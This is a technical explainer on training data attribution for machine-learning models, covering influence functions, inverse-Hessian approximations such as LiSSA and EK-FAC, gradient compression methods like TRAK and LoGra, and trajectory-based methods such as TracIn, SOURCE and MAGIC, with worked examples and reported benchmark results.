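To find s, we solve the equation Hs = ∇ℓ(q; θ). Iterative methods can do this if they can multiply H by any given list v, which is possible without forming H. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. One can approximate it by computing the gradient at θ + δv and at θ − δv for a small δ, subtracting the second from the first, and dividing by 2δ. Koh and Liang used an algorithm that computes Hv exactly in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

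**Conjugate gradients.** The solution s is also the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

½ sᵀHs − sᵀ∇ℓ(q; θ)

The method of conjugate gradients moves down this bowl in a series of directions that do not undo one another's progress. In exact arithmetic, it reaches the bottom in at most as many steps as there are parameters, and a good approximation usually takes far fewer. But each step needs a Hessian-vector product over the whole training set, as *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) explains. Using a small random batch instead adds noise, which makes conjugate gradients work poorly.

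**LiSSA.** The linear time stochastic second-order algorithm works with small batches. It starts from a guess for s and repeats the update

s ← s − α × (H̃s − ∇ℓ(q; θ))

where H̃ is the Hessian of the current batch and α is a step size. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the bowl. In the regression, with all three points in the batch, α = 0.1 and a start at zero, s takes the values −0.143, −0.219 and −0.260 and approaches −0.306. Multiplying −0.306 by the third point's gradient and dividing by 3 gives the estimate of 0.328 again. With α = 0.5, the error would grow by a third at every step and s would never settle.

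In a model with many parameters, the curvature differs between directions, and the Hessian's eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The standard condition for LiSSA keeps the step size α below one divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction. Steps that small make very slow progress in the flat directions, so LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

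Researchers have also found LiSSA's settings hard to choose. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) calculate the settings from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and the sum of all its eigenvalues, which they estimate with Hessian-vector products. For ResNet-18, the largest eigenvalue was about 270, and they recommend a step size of 0.003, batches of at least 100 images and 150 steps. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, it was about 5,600, and they recommend a step size of 0.0002, at least 200 tokens per batch and 2,000 steps. If the batches are too small, LiSSA may fail to converge even with a suitable step size. On ResNet-18, the average of ten runs with batches of 10 approached the final answer more slowly than a single run with batches of 100.

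Stopping early leaves the solution unconverged in the flat directions, and Wang and colleagues found that good influence estimates depend on these directions. Their method rescales each LiSSA step with EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the curvature, and needs only hundreds of iterations. In many settings its linear datamodeling score was around 0.5, and averaging over models trained with different random seeds often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network, the score was 0.25 with EK-FAC alone and 0.6 with the new method and averaging. Because the second score includes averaging, the more accurate inverse-Hessian-vector product may not explain the whole gain.

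For the largest models, researchers often avoid long iterations by approximating the Hessian with small matrices, as K-FAC does, or by compressing the gradients.

### Damping

Flat directions make the formula unstable or undefined, even if it is solved exactly. If an eigenvalue is 0.001, the inverse multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by 1,000, so small errors become large ones. If an eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian has no inverse. Damping adds a small positive number λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal, which raises every eigenvalue by λ. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for the eigenvalue 0.001 falls from 1,000 to 91, while the multiplier for an eigenvalue of 4 barely changes, from 0.250 to 0.249.

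The Hessian of a neural network can also have negative eigenvalues, because training may stop at a point where the loss curves downwards in some directions. A small λ does not fix this, so researchers often replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits but treats the logits as linear in the parameters. With the usual classification loss, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive λ makes it invertible.

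The choice of λ affects the scores. Apart from a constant factor, as Klochkov and Liu show, the damped inverse multiplies the part of the gradient that lies along a direction with eigenvalue λⱼ by

λ / (λⱼ + λ)

λ was 5 for OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters whose largest eigenvalue was about 780. This keeps 0.6% of the gradient in the sharpest direction and 91% in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5. If λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, all directions count equally and the ranking is the same as for the plain product of the two gradients.

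Klochkov and Liu compared the gradients of ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each to see what the sharp directions contribute. Applying the inverse Hessian generally made the gradients of unrelated sentences less alike, so the paraphrases stood out more clearly. Klochkov and Liu suggest that sharp directions may represent general features of language, such as sentence structure, while flat directions hold more specific information, but twenty sentences are too few to establish this.

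Damping also changes what the score estimates. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) shows that λ acts as the strength of a pull towards the trained parameters. The damped score estimates what would happen if the model adjusted to the missing example but was penalized for moving away from those parameters. In the regression, λ = 1 shrinks the estimated shift for the third point from −0.230 to −0.189, further from the true −0.643.

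### What the derivation assumes

The derivation depends on four assumptions:

- The trained parameters minimise the training loss, so that its gradient is zero.
- The losses have second derivatives.
- The training loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, and its Hessian is invertible.
- Removing one example is a small enough change for the rate at ε = 0 to hold throughout.

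The three-point regression meets the first three conditions, but its estimate for the third point was poor because it violates the fourth. Neural networks usually violate several. Sindlinger and colleagues note that a network's loss often has flat or downward-curving directions and that training rarely runs until it converges, so even an exactly computed score may differ from the leave-one-out effect.

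Koh and Liang examined two of these violations. When training stops short of a minimum, the leftover gradient shifts the estimate for every example by about the same amount, so comparisons between examples remain meaningful near a minimum. They also tested a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, where the second derivative does not exist. The influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they rounded off the corner in the influence calculation but not in training, the estimates for the 100 most influential examples had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining. The hidden units in the animal classifier have a similar corner at zero.

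### The 2017 comparison with retraining

In their main test, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 MNIST digits and chose a test digit that it misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that digit, they removed the image, retrained the model and measured the change in the test digit's loss. The estimates computed with conjugate gradients closely matched the measured changes. LiSSA was also accurate when they averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, with one training image per step. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

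Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies the convexity assumption, so the theory predicts a close match. In a harder second test, Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network on a tenth of the images for 500,000 steps. The network had still not converged, and its Hessian was not positive in every direction. With a damping of 0.01, the estimates for the 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured changes.

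This was encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the animal classifier. The correlation also covers only images that already had high scores, so it doesn't measure how many influential images the method missed. For each removal, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again from random values. This avoided adding random noise to the comparison, but it also kept the retrained network close to the original, where a local estimate is most likely to be right.

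## Reducing the cost for large models

A language model layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 560 terabytes.

The gradients are also too large to store easily. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient of one training example takes 14 GB at two bytes per number. To rank a million examples, a researcher must either store 14 petabytes or recompute every gradient for each new batch of queries. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers reduces the total to about 131 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk.

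Most methods for large models therefore approximate the curvature, compress the gradients, or do both. A few avoid the Hessian or the training gradients.

### Estimating curvature from gradients

The Gauss-Newton matrix, the usual substitute for the Hessian, can be estimated from gradients alone. Let G be a table with one row per training example and one column per parameter, filled with the slopes. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, write the damped estimate as

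H ≈ GᵀG + λI

Each entry of GᵀG is the product of the gradients for two parameters, summed over all training examples. The three-point regression has only one parameter, so GᵀG is the sum of the squared gradients, 0.643² + 2.571² + 3.214² = 17.4, compared with an exact curvature of 14.

GᵀG is close to the exact curvature only because the model's errors are about one in size. If all the errors were ten times smaller, GᵀG would be a hundred times smaller, but the exact curvature would still be 14. For a classifier, a researcher can avoid this problem by computing the gradients with labels drawn at random from the model's predictions instead of the true labels.

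For a large model GᵀG is as big as the Hessian, so it still has to be reduced to something a computer can invert.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes use of the way a layer's gradient is built. Let a be the list of numbers entering the layer and g the list of slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. The slope for the weight that connects input i to output j is then aᵢ × gⱼ. The curvature entry for two weights is the average of a product of four numbers, aᵢ gⱼ aₖ gₗ, and K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages:

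(average of aᵢaₖ) × (average of gⱼgₗ)

The averages for the inputs form a matrix A, and those for the output slopes form a matrix S. In the example layer, each is 4,096 × 4,096, so 33.6 million entries replace 2.8 × 10¹⁴. If V is the query's gradient for this layer, with a row for each output and a column for each input, its product with the inverse curvature is

S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

K-FAC treats each layer separately, so it ignores curvature between weights in different layers. Inverting its factors A and S takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, compared with about 5 × 10²¹ for the layer's full block.

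Splitting the average is exact when a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output slopes, but it can be far off when they are not. Suppose a layer has a single weight and there are two examples, one with input a = 1 and output slope g = 2, and the other with a = 3 and g = 0. The true average of a²g² is 2, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² (5) by the average of g² (2) and gets 10.

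EK-FAC corrects this kind of error. The eigenvectors of A and S define 16.8 million perpendicular directions for the layer's weights. K-FAC estimates the curvature in each direction as an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one in another pass over the data. For the single weight above, it would measure the correct value, 2. To process a query, EK-FAC rotates V into these directions, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back. A common choice for λ is a tenth of the average eigenvalue.

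The researcher fits these matrices once per model, but she must recompute the gradient of every training example for each batch of queries, because the full gradients are too large to keep. Li and colleagues timed both steps on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 232,585 passages of text. On one graphics processor, fitting the matrices took 7 hours and scoring a batch of queries took 20. EK-FAC needed only 2.1 GiB (about 2.3 GB) of storage, and its linear datamodeling score of 0.39 was the highest of the methods they compared. Compressing the processed query gradients lets more queries share each pass over the training data.

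*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* points out that splitting the curvature into factors causes errors that more data does not remove. Standard EK-FAC also covers only linear and convolutional layers.

### Random projection in TRAK and LoGra

TRAK compresses each gradient to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix with k rows. This projection roughly preserves the angles between the gradients, with an error in the cosine of about 1/√k, which is 0.03 for k = 1,024 and 0.004 for k = 65,536. The curvature matrix then has only k × k entries, so a computer can invert it directly if k is not too large. TRAK uses the log-odds of the correct answer as the outcome and averages its scores over several trained models.

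With this approach, the researcher computes and stores the compressed training gradients once. For each new query, the researcher computes only the query's gradient and its dot product with each stored gradient. However, the size of the random matrix can be a problem, since reducing the example layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers would take a matrix with 6.9 × 10¹⁰ entries.

LoGra avoids this by projecting a and g before multiplying them. If it reduces each to 64 numbers, their products form a 64 × 64 matrix, which again has 4,096 entries. The two projection matrices together have 524,288 entries, and LoGra never has to form the full gradient. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 200 such layers, so each training example takes about 1.6 MB and a million examples take 1.6 TB. That is more than the 131 GB in the opening example, but about 9,000 times less than the full gradients would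 take.

Stronger compression makes the scores less accurate. When Li and colleagues divided the lengths of both a and g by 32 on GPT-2 small, LoGra had a linear datamodeling score of 0.14 and used 64 GiB of storage. Dividing by 16 raised the score to 0.21 and the storage to 144 GiB, and dividing by 8 raised them to 0.31 and 575 GiB. With 575 GiB stored, a batch of queries took 211 seconds, including 204 seconds to load the stored gradients.

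LoRIF reduces the loading time by storing each projected gradient matrix as the product of two thin matrices, often just two vectors. It also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature. At the same projection size, this cut the time from 211 seconds to 7. Both steps lose information, but the space they save allows a larger projection. LoRIF needed 17 GiB to reach a score of 0.21, while LoGra needed 144 GiB.

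The first pass over the training data still requires a lot of computation. Preparing the LoGra store took 68 hours on one H200 processor for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, and 180 hours on two H200s for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million examples. Li and colleagues note that developers often train on each example only once or a few times, so computing every gradient again can take about as much computation as the training itself.

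Models of this size could not be retrained to check the scores, so the tail-patch test was used instead. It trains the finished model for one step on the highest-ranked examples for a query and measures how much the query's probability rises. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rise was 0.99% for LoRIF and 0.55% for LoGra, which used two and a half times as much storage. This is weaker evidence than retraining, because training a finished model on an example again is different from leaving it out from the start.

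### TrackStar

Some training examples have large gradients in almost every direction, often because the model predicts them badly. They can appear near the top of the ranking for unrelated queries. TrackStar, a method designed for tracing facts to pretraining text, corrects for this in four steps:

1. Divide each slope by the square root of the optimiser's running average of its square, so that parameters with consistently large slopes do not dominate.
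2. Project the result inside each layer, as LoGra does.
3. Multiply it by the inverse square root of the curvature matrix. The query and the training example both receive this factor, so their dot product contains the full inverse.
4. Scale each gradient to length one.

The score is then the cosine of the angle between the two corrected gradients. Suppose that after the third step the query is (1, 0) and two training examples are (10, 10) and (3, 0). The plain dot products are 10 and 3, so the first example ranks higher. After scaling, the scores are 0.71 and 1, and the order is reversed.

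The full version of TrackStar also mixes query gradients into the curvature matrix, which reduces the weight of features that all the queries share, such as a question format. It needs similar resources to LoGra, plus a record of the optimiser's averages. The normalisation discards the size of the effect, so the score no longer estimates how much the query's loss would rise if the training example were removed.

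### Whether better curvature helps

The simplest option is to leave out the curvature and take the dot product or cosine of the two gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues describe this as replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, and say there are reasons to think it is a better approximation than it sounds. Applying TracIn to only the final model and assuming a constant step size gives the same score.

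Li and colleagues tested the plain dot product on GPT-2 small, using gradients projected in the same way as LoGra's. Its linear datamodeling score was 0.06, compared with LoGra's 0.31. Most of LoGra's accuracy therefore came from its curvature matrices, which took 13 minutes to compute and invert. The time per batch of queries was nearly the same for both methods.

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) asks whether more accurate curvature estimates keep improving the scores or whether the gains become too small to justify the extra computation. Its title indicates that accuracy matters, but the paper notes that influence functions might tolerate some approximation errors and be very sensitive to others. EK-FAC scores 0.39 and LoGra 0.31, but this does not settle the question because EK-FAC uses a different curvature estimate and also omits projection.

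In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison between EK-FAC with full matrices and EK-FAC with inputs and output slopes projected to 64 numbers each. They trained three language models further on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. They kept everything else the same, so random variation between runs did not affect the results. For each version of EK-FAC, they measured the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the actual changes in loss on 64 other passages.

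| Model | Full EK-FAC | Time | Projected EK-FAC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.66 | 17 s | 0.70 | 15 s |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.43 | 447 s | 0.42 | 50 s |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 0.40 | 3,444 s | 0.30 | 126 s |

Full matrices had a clear advantage only on the largest model, where they took 27 times as long. They may have helped more there because 64 numbers are a smaller fraction of a wider layer. The small differences in the first two rows may be due to chance, since the test used only one training run per model and 50 removed passages. On GPT-2, methods that follow the training run, such as MAGIC and SOURCE, scored higher than either version but took much longer.

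The evidence for using some curvature is therefore strong, while the gain from refining it further seems to vary with the model.

### Sampling nearby models

The local Bayesian influence function, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, needs neither the Hessian nor the gradients of individual examples. Starting from the trained parameters, the researcher takes many small steps, each of which combines a gradient step on a batch of data, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. This produces a collection of slightly different models. She records the loss of every training example and every query under each of them and computes

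influence of z on q = Cov(ℓ(z; θ), ℓ(q; θ))

The covariance is positive if the models that do worse on z also tend to do worse on q. This is what we would expect if z supported the prediction. (The paper uses the opposite sign.)

In the three-point regression, without the pull, this procedure samples θ from a normal distribution with mean 1.643 and variance 1/14. The covariance between the losses on the third point and the query (2, 4) is 0.420. The influence function gave 0.328 because it does not include the curvature of these two losses. Both estimates are far below the true rise in the query's loss, 1.745.

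The method doesn't fit a curvature matrix, but it has to run each sampled model on every training example and every query. It then computes the covariances for all pairs from the same recorded losses. For language models, the losses of individual tokens give a score for every pair of tokens without extra sampling. In Pythia-2.8B, the method linked words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle".

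*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that its method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models. That test used 2,000 sampled models, 400 training sequences and 18 queries, so EK-FAC's long preparation was used to compute very few scores. Running 2,000 sampled models on a million training examples would require two billion forward passes. On image networks with about 2 million parameters, EK-FAC was around five times faster.

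In retraining tests on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC were about equally accurate, though the Bayesian method did slightly better when there were few candidate examples. EK-FAC did better on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters. The Bayesian method's scores depend on the step size and the strength of the pull, and the strength of the pull is part of the definition of what the method measures. The conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* list how to choose these settings as an open problem and report that the method scales to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

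### Learned embeddings

Comparing embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that represent texts, takes much less computation than comparing gradients, but it usually measures similarity rather than influence. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AirRep, a method that trains an embedding model to predict the results of retraining.

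AirRep starts with an existing embedding model with 30 million parameters and trains it to predict which of two training sets gives a language model the lower loss on a test example. The data for this came from fine-tuning a language model with 0.5 billion parameters 10,000 times, each time on a random set of 1,000 examples, and recording its losses on separate test examples. Training excluded pairs of sets with almost equal losses, because noise could have decided their order. To score a set, AirRep adds up the embeddings of its examples, with more weight on those whose similarity to the test example is strongly positive or strongly negative.

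After this training, one pass through the small model turns each text into 384 numbers. At two bytes per number, a million examples take less than a gigabyte. On four datasets that the embedding model had not seen, AirRep's average linear datamodeling score was 0.26, against 0.18 for LoGra and 0.08 for the original embedding model. AirRep processed examples about 80 times faster than LoGra and used about a fiftieth of the storage. Without the weighting of set members, it scored 0.20.

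The comparison somewhat favours AirRep, because AirRep is trained to rank random subsets by their effect on the loss, which is also what the linear datamodeling score tests. But Sun and colleagues found that it also worked well for other purposes. Models fine-tuned on the examples it selected performed about as well as those trained on LoGra's selections.

A smaller version trained from scratch for each new task uses less total processor time than LoGra after about 475,000 examples, the point at which both have used 5.6 processor-hours. The version trained on the 0.5-billion-parameter model also predicted effects in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so retraining may not always be necessary.

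However, AirRep computes its scores from the text alone, so it gives the same scores for two models that learned from the same data but behave differently, and it cannot explain the difference. Sun and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning, not on pretraining.

### Training on the output

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train the model on its output and see which training examples are affected, rather than asking how a training example affects the output. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model and trains one for ten steps to lower the loss on the generated text and the other for ten steps to raise it. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

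The influence formula helps explain why this can work. If s is a small step in the parameters, the difference between the losses at θ + s and θ − s is approximately 2 × sᵀ∇ℓ(z; θ). DABGO's steps are proportional to F⁻¹∇ℓ(q; θ), where F holds the average squared slope of each parameter. The difference is therefore proportional to

∇ℓ(q; θ)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

This formula is the influence score with F in place of the Hessian. It is symmetric, so the query and the example have the same effect on each other. This equality is only approximate once the steps are large enough to change the slopes.

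The researcher computes F once and stores one number per parameter. Each query requires twenty updates and two forward passes over the training data, but no stored gradients. This is practical for a few outputs but not for thousands. F also omits all interactions between parameters. Because DABGO takes the absolute difference, its scores do not distinguish examples that supported the output from those that worked against it.

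Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models trained on Wikipedia abstracts or books. They used a variant of the tail-patch test that counts probability changes in either direction. With ten Wikipedia passages per query, the average change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25 (a text-search formula based on word overlap) and 9% for TrackStar, which did about as well as random passages. TrackStar ran without its query-specific curvature, which may have lowered its result. The test also suits DABGO because both ignore the sign of the effect.

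As a more direct check, Berdoz and colleagues removed each method's 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages and retrained the book model. They tested four generated sentences, and removing DABGO's passages raised the loss most. This is a small sample, but the result agrees with the tail-patch scores.

### Software

Several libraries implement these methods, and how they handle gradients can greatly affect the computing resources needed. Bergson, released in 2026, can store full or projected gradients and includes TrackStar and EK-FAC. dattri-LLM, from the same year, can attach to an existing training program and record the gradients as that program runs.

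For a text, the gradient of a layer is the sum of the products of a and g over all tokens. dattri-LLM can store a and g for each token instead of the gradient, without losing information. In a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, this saves space for texts shorter than 2,048 tokens. For example, a text of 512 tokens takes 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. However, comparing two texts stored this way requires comparing every token in one with every token in the other, which is slow for long texts. The library therefore estimates the resources both options need for each layer and uses the one that needs fewer.

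Liu and colleagues, who developed dattri-LLM, compared it with other libraries on four H200 processors, using 512 training passages of 512 tokens. For EK-FAC on a 7-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM processed 84 passages per second and Bergson processed 0.5. On a 3-billion-parameter model, processing one passage at a time, dattri-LLM needed 13 GB of memory and Bergson needed 91 GB. Only dattri-LLM could run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, at 5.6 passages per second. At that rate, a million passages would take about 50 hours.

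Most of this gap arises because dattri-LLM used projected curvature matrices, while Bergson computed them in full. When both used full matrices on a model with 410 million parameters, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds for one query and Bergson took 278. With 16 queries, they took 230 and 461 seconds. Bergson was slightly faster for plain dot products of projected gradients. LogIX, an older library that also uses projection, is a fairer comparison for the larger models. It processed 24 passages per second, while dattri-LLM processed 84.

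### Choosing a method

No experiment compares all of these methods, so the following choices are based on results from different models and tests. They apply when the researcher cannot retrain the model many times.

| Model size | A few queries | Thousands of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 500 million parameters | EK-FAC with full matrices; DABGO if the sign of the effect does not matter | LoGra or LoRIF, with the largest projection that storage allows |
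| 1 to 10 billion | EK-FAC, projected if time is short; local Bayesian influence for individual tokens and a few hundred candidate examples (tested up to about 3 billion) | LoRIF; AirRep for fine-tuning sets of more than about 500,000 examples |
| 70 billion or more | Projected EK-FAC on a preselected part of the training data | LoRIF, if the budget allows one gradient pass over the data |

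## Following the training run instead of the final model

Influence functions, and the versions of them that take less compute, use the gradients and curvature of the finished model and treat that model as the lowest point of the training loss. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes several situations in which this approach fails.

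Training often stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Gradient descent moves the parameters quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply and slowly in flat ones, so a short run changes them little in the flat directions. The influence function assumes that the run reached the minimum in every direction, so it overstates what an example contributed in the flat ones. It also ignores when each example was used, although later updates can weaken the effect of an early one. Language models add another difficulty because developers pretrain them on one dataset and fine-tune them on another. An influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, even though fine-tuning may have erased part of what the model learned in pretraining.

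The alternative is to save information during training and follow an example's effect through the run.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the influence of a training example z on a query q as the total fall in the query's loss during the steps that used z. If each step uses one example, the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

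Measuring this directly would require the researcher to know the query before training starts, so TracIn estimates it from gradients. A step of size η on z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z; θ), and by the chain rule the query's loss falls by about

η × ∇ℓ(q; θ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Suppose training in the three-point regression starts at θ = 0, where the query (2, 4) has a loss of 8. A step of size 0.01 on the third point, (3, 6), moves θ to 0.18 and lowers the query's loss by 1.375. The formula gives an estimate of 0.01 × −8 × −18 = 1.44 for this drop. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues compared such estimates with the actual changes in loss for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

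If a step uses a batch of b examples, each example receives 1/b of its product. Saving the parameters at every step would take too much space, so the practical version adds up the products at a few saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, q) = sum over checkpoints i of ηᵢ × ∇ℓ(q; θᵢ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θᵢ)

The checkpoint version treats each example as if the model had trained on it once between consecutive checkpoints, using the later checkpoint's parameters. Two identical examples therefore get the same score. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that they would almost certainly get different scores in the step-by-step version.

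TracIn's results depend on which checkpoints it uses. Garima and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-56 and ranked the photographs by their influence on their own loss. This influence tends to be high when a label is wrong. With both methods limited to the network's last layer, TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled photographs in the top fifth of its ranking, while influence functions placed fewer than half there. TracIn found a larger share of mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learned different classes at different times. On the digit network, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. Even so, *Unlearning Traces the Influential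 Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation.

### What TracIn leaves out

TracIn adds up the changes that an example made to the parameters as if each change lasted until the end of training. Later steps can shrink these changes, as a model with one parameter θ and the loss ½cθ² shows. The gradient is cθ, so each step of size η multiplies the parameter, and any earlier change to it, by 1 − ηc. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature c of 1, the factor is 0.9. Only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of a change made 50 steps before the end remains, but TracIn counts all of it. In a flat direction with a curvature of 0.01, the factor is 0.999 and 95% of the change remains.

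Now suppose an example pushes the parameter with a slope of 1 at each of 50 steps. The table gives the parameter's total shift under each of the three methods, omitting constants they all share. "Unrolling" adds up what remains of each push.

| Curvature | TracIn | Unrolling | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 100 |

TracIn's estimate is nearly right in the flat direction but five times too high in the sharp one. The influence function's estimate is accurate in the sharp direction but about twenty times too high in the flat one, along which the parameters have barely moved after 50 steps.

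TracIn's scores can also keep growing after the model has stopped changing. If training on the regression continues at the minimum, with all three points in each batch and a step size of 0.03, the three gradients cancel and θ stays at 1.643, but each step still adds 0.046 to the third point's score. After 1,000 steps these additions total 46, although the query's loss fell by only 7.7 in the entire run. The other two points receive equally meaningless negative scores that offset these additions, so the total remains correct.

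Garima and colleagues argue that leave-one-out effects are the wrong target when the data contains near-copies, and TracIn gives credit to each copy. But this means TracIn measures something other than the effect of removing an example, and its success at finding wrong labels doesn't show that it can predict that effect.

### Exact unrolling

Unrolling estimates the effect of a removal by following each push through all later updates. If training uses gradient descent with batches of b examples, removing z shifts the final parameters by about the sum, over every step k that used z, of

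(ηₖ / b) × [product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over all later steps t] × ∇ℓ(z; θₖ)

Here I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch at step t. Each factor I − ηₜHₜ corresponds to the 0.9 in the one-parameter model. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient gives the estimated rise in the query's loss, so a positive score again marks a supporting example. The formula does not require convergence or a single minimum, and it accounts for when the model saw z.

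However, it needs the parameters from every step. For the animal classifier, one copy of the parameters takes 1.2 MB, so a run of 10,000 steps takes 12 GB. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 100,000 copies at two bytes per number would take 1.4 petabytes. When Bae and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2024, they knew of exact unrolling only on models with up to 300,000 parameters. For larger models, some researchers unrolled only the last pass over the data, which misses any effect an example had earlier.

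### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues' own method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient, curvature and step size as constant within each. Over a segment of K steps, in a direction with curvature σ, an earlier push keeps a fraction

exp(−ηKσ)

of its size, and an example with average slope g adds a new push of

g × (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

For the sharp direction in the table, the first formula gives 0.7%, while the exact figure is 0.5%. To find what a pretraining example contributed to a fine-tuned model, the researcher multiplies the example's push in the pretraining segment by the fraction that survives the fine-tuning segment. She doesn't need to know the exact steps at which the model saw the example.

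With a single segment, the second formula behaves much like g / (σ + λ), where λ = 1/(ηK), which is an influence function with damping. The derivation links damping to the length of training, since a shorter run gives a larger λ. It also supplies a value for λ, which researchers otherwise choose by hand. For 50 steps of size 0.1, λ is 0.2.

The experiments used six checkpoints, usually grouped into three segments, and EK-FAC for the curvature. This takes six times as much computation as an ordinary EK-FAC influence function. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces this to three times as much. On models with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters, SOURCE generally had higher linear datamodeling scores than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions. The exception was a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 when all methods averaged their scores over ten training runs. All methods did much worse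 at predicting the effect of removing a single example, where retraining noise is largest relative to the effect.

SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the theory predicts it. Bae and colleagues trained two networks for only three passes on data with many corrupted labels or target values. SOURCE did best on these networks, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on fully trained models. SOURCE also performed strongly when a network learned from one set of images and then another, and the task was to predict how removing images from the first set would affect the final model.

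### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the averages and computes the derivative exactly. It gives every training example a weight of 1. The derivative measures how the query's loss would respond to a small change in each weight if the entire run were repeated with the same starting values and data order. Because the randomness is fixed, the derivative describes one particular network.

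The calculation runs backwards through training:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one step, recover the parameters and batch from that point, and compute how the weight of each example in the batch affected the loss through that update.
3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the parameters before the update, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.
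4. Add up each example's contributions.

The REPLAY algorithm makes this possible without storing every intermediate model. According to *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning data, REPLAY rebuilds a missing model by rerunning the updates from the nearest earlier checkpoint. For T training steps, it needs on the order of T log T steps of computation but only log T stored states.

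Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random portions of the data and retraining with the same randomness. With 1% removed, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the scores from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude. TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average over training runs, so a test on one fixed run is harder for them than their usual tests.

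The derivative is exact, but the prediction is still a linear extrapolation from it, and accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. In the fully trained three-point regression, MAGIC would give the same estimate for the third point as the influence function. Both would underestimate the effect of removing that point, because removing one point in three is a large change.

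MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in a weight does not change the derivative drastically. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and adjusting them can take work. The simple workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then do not measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

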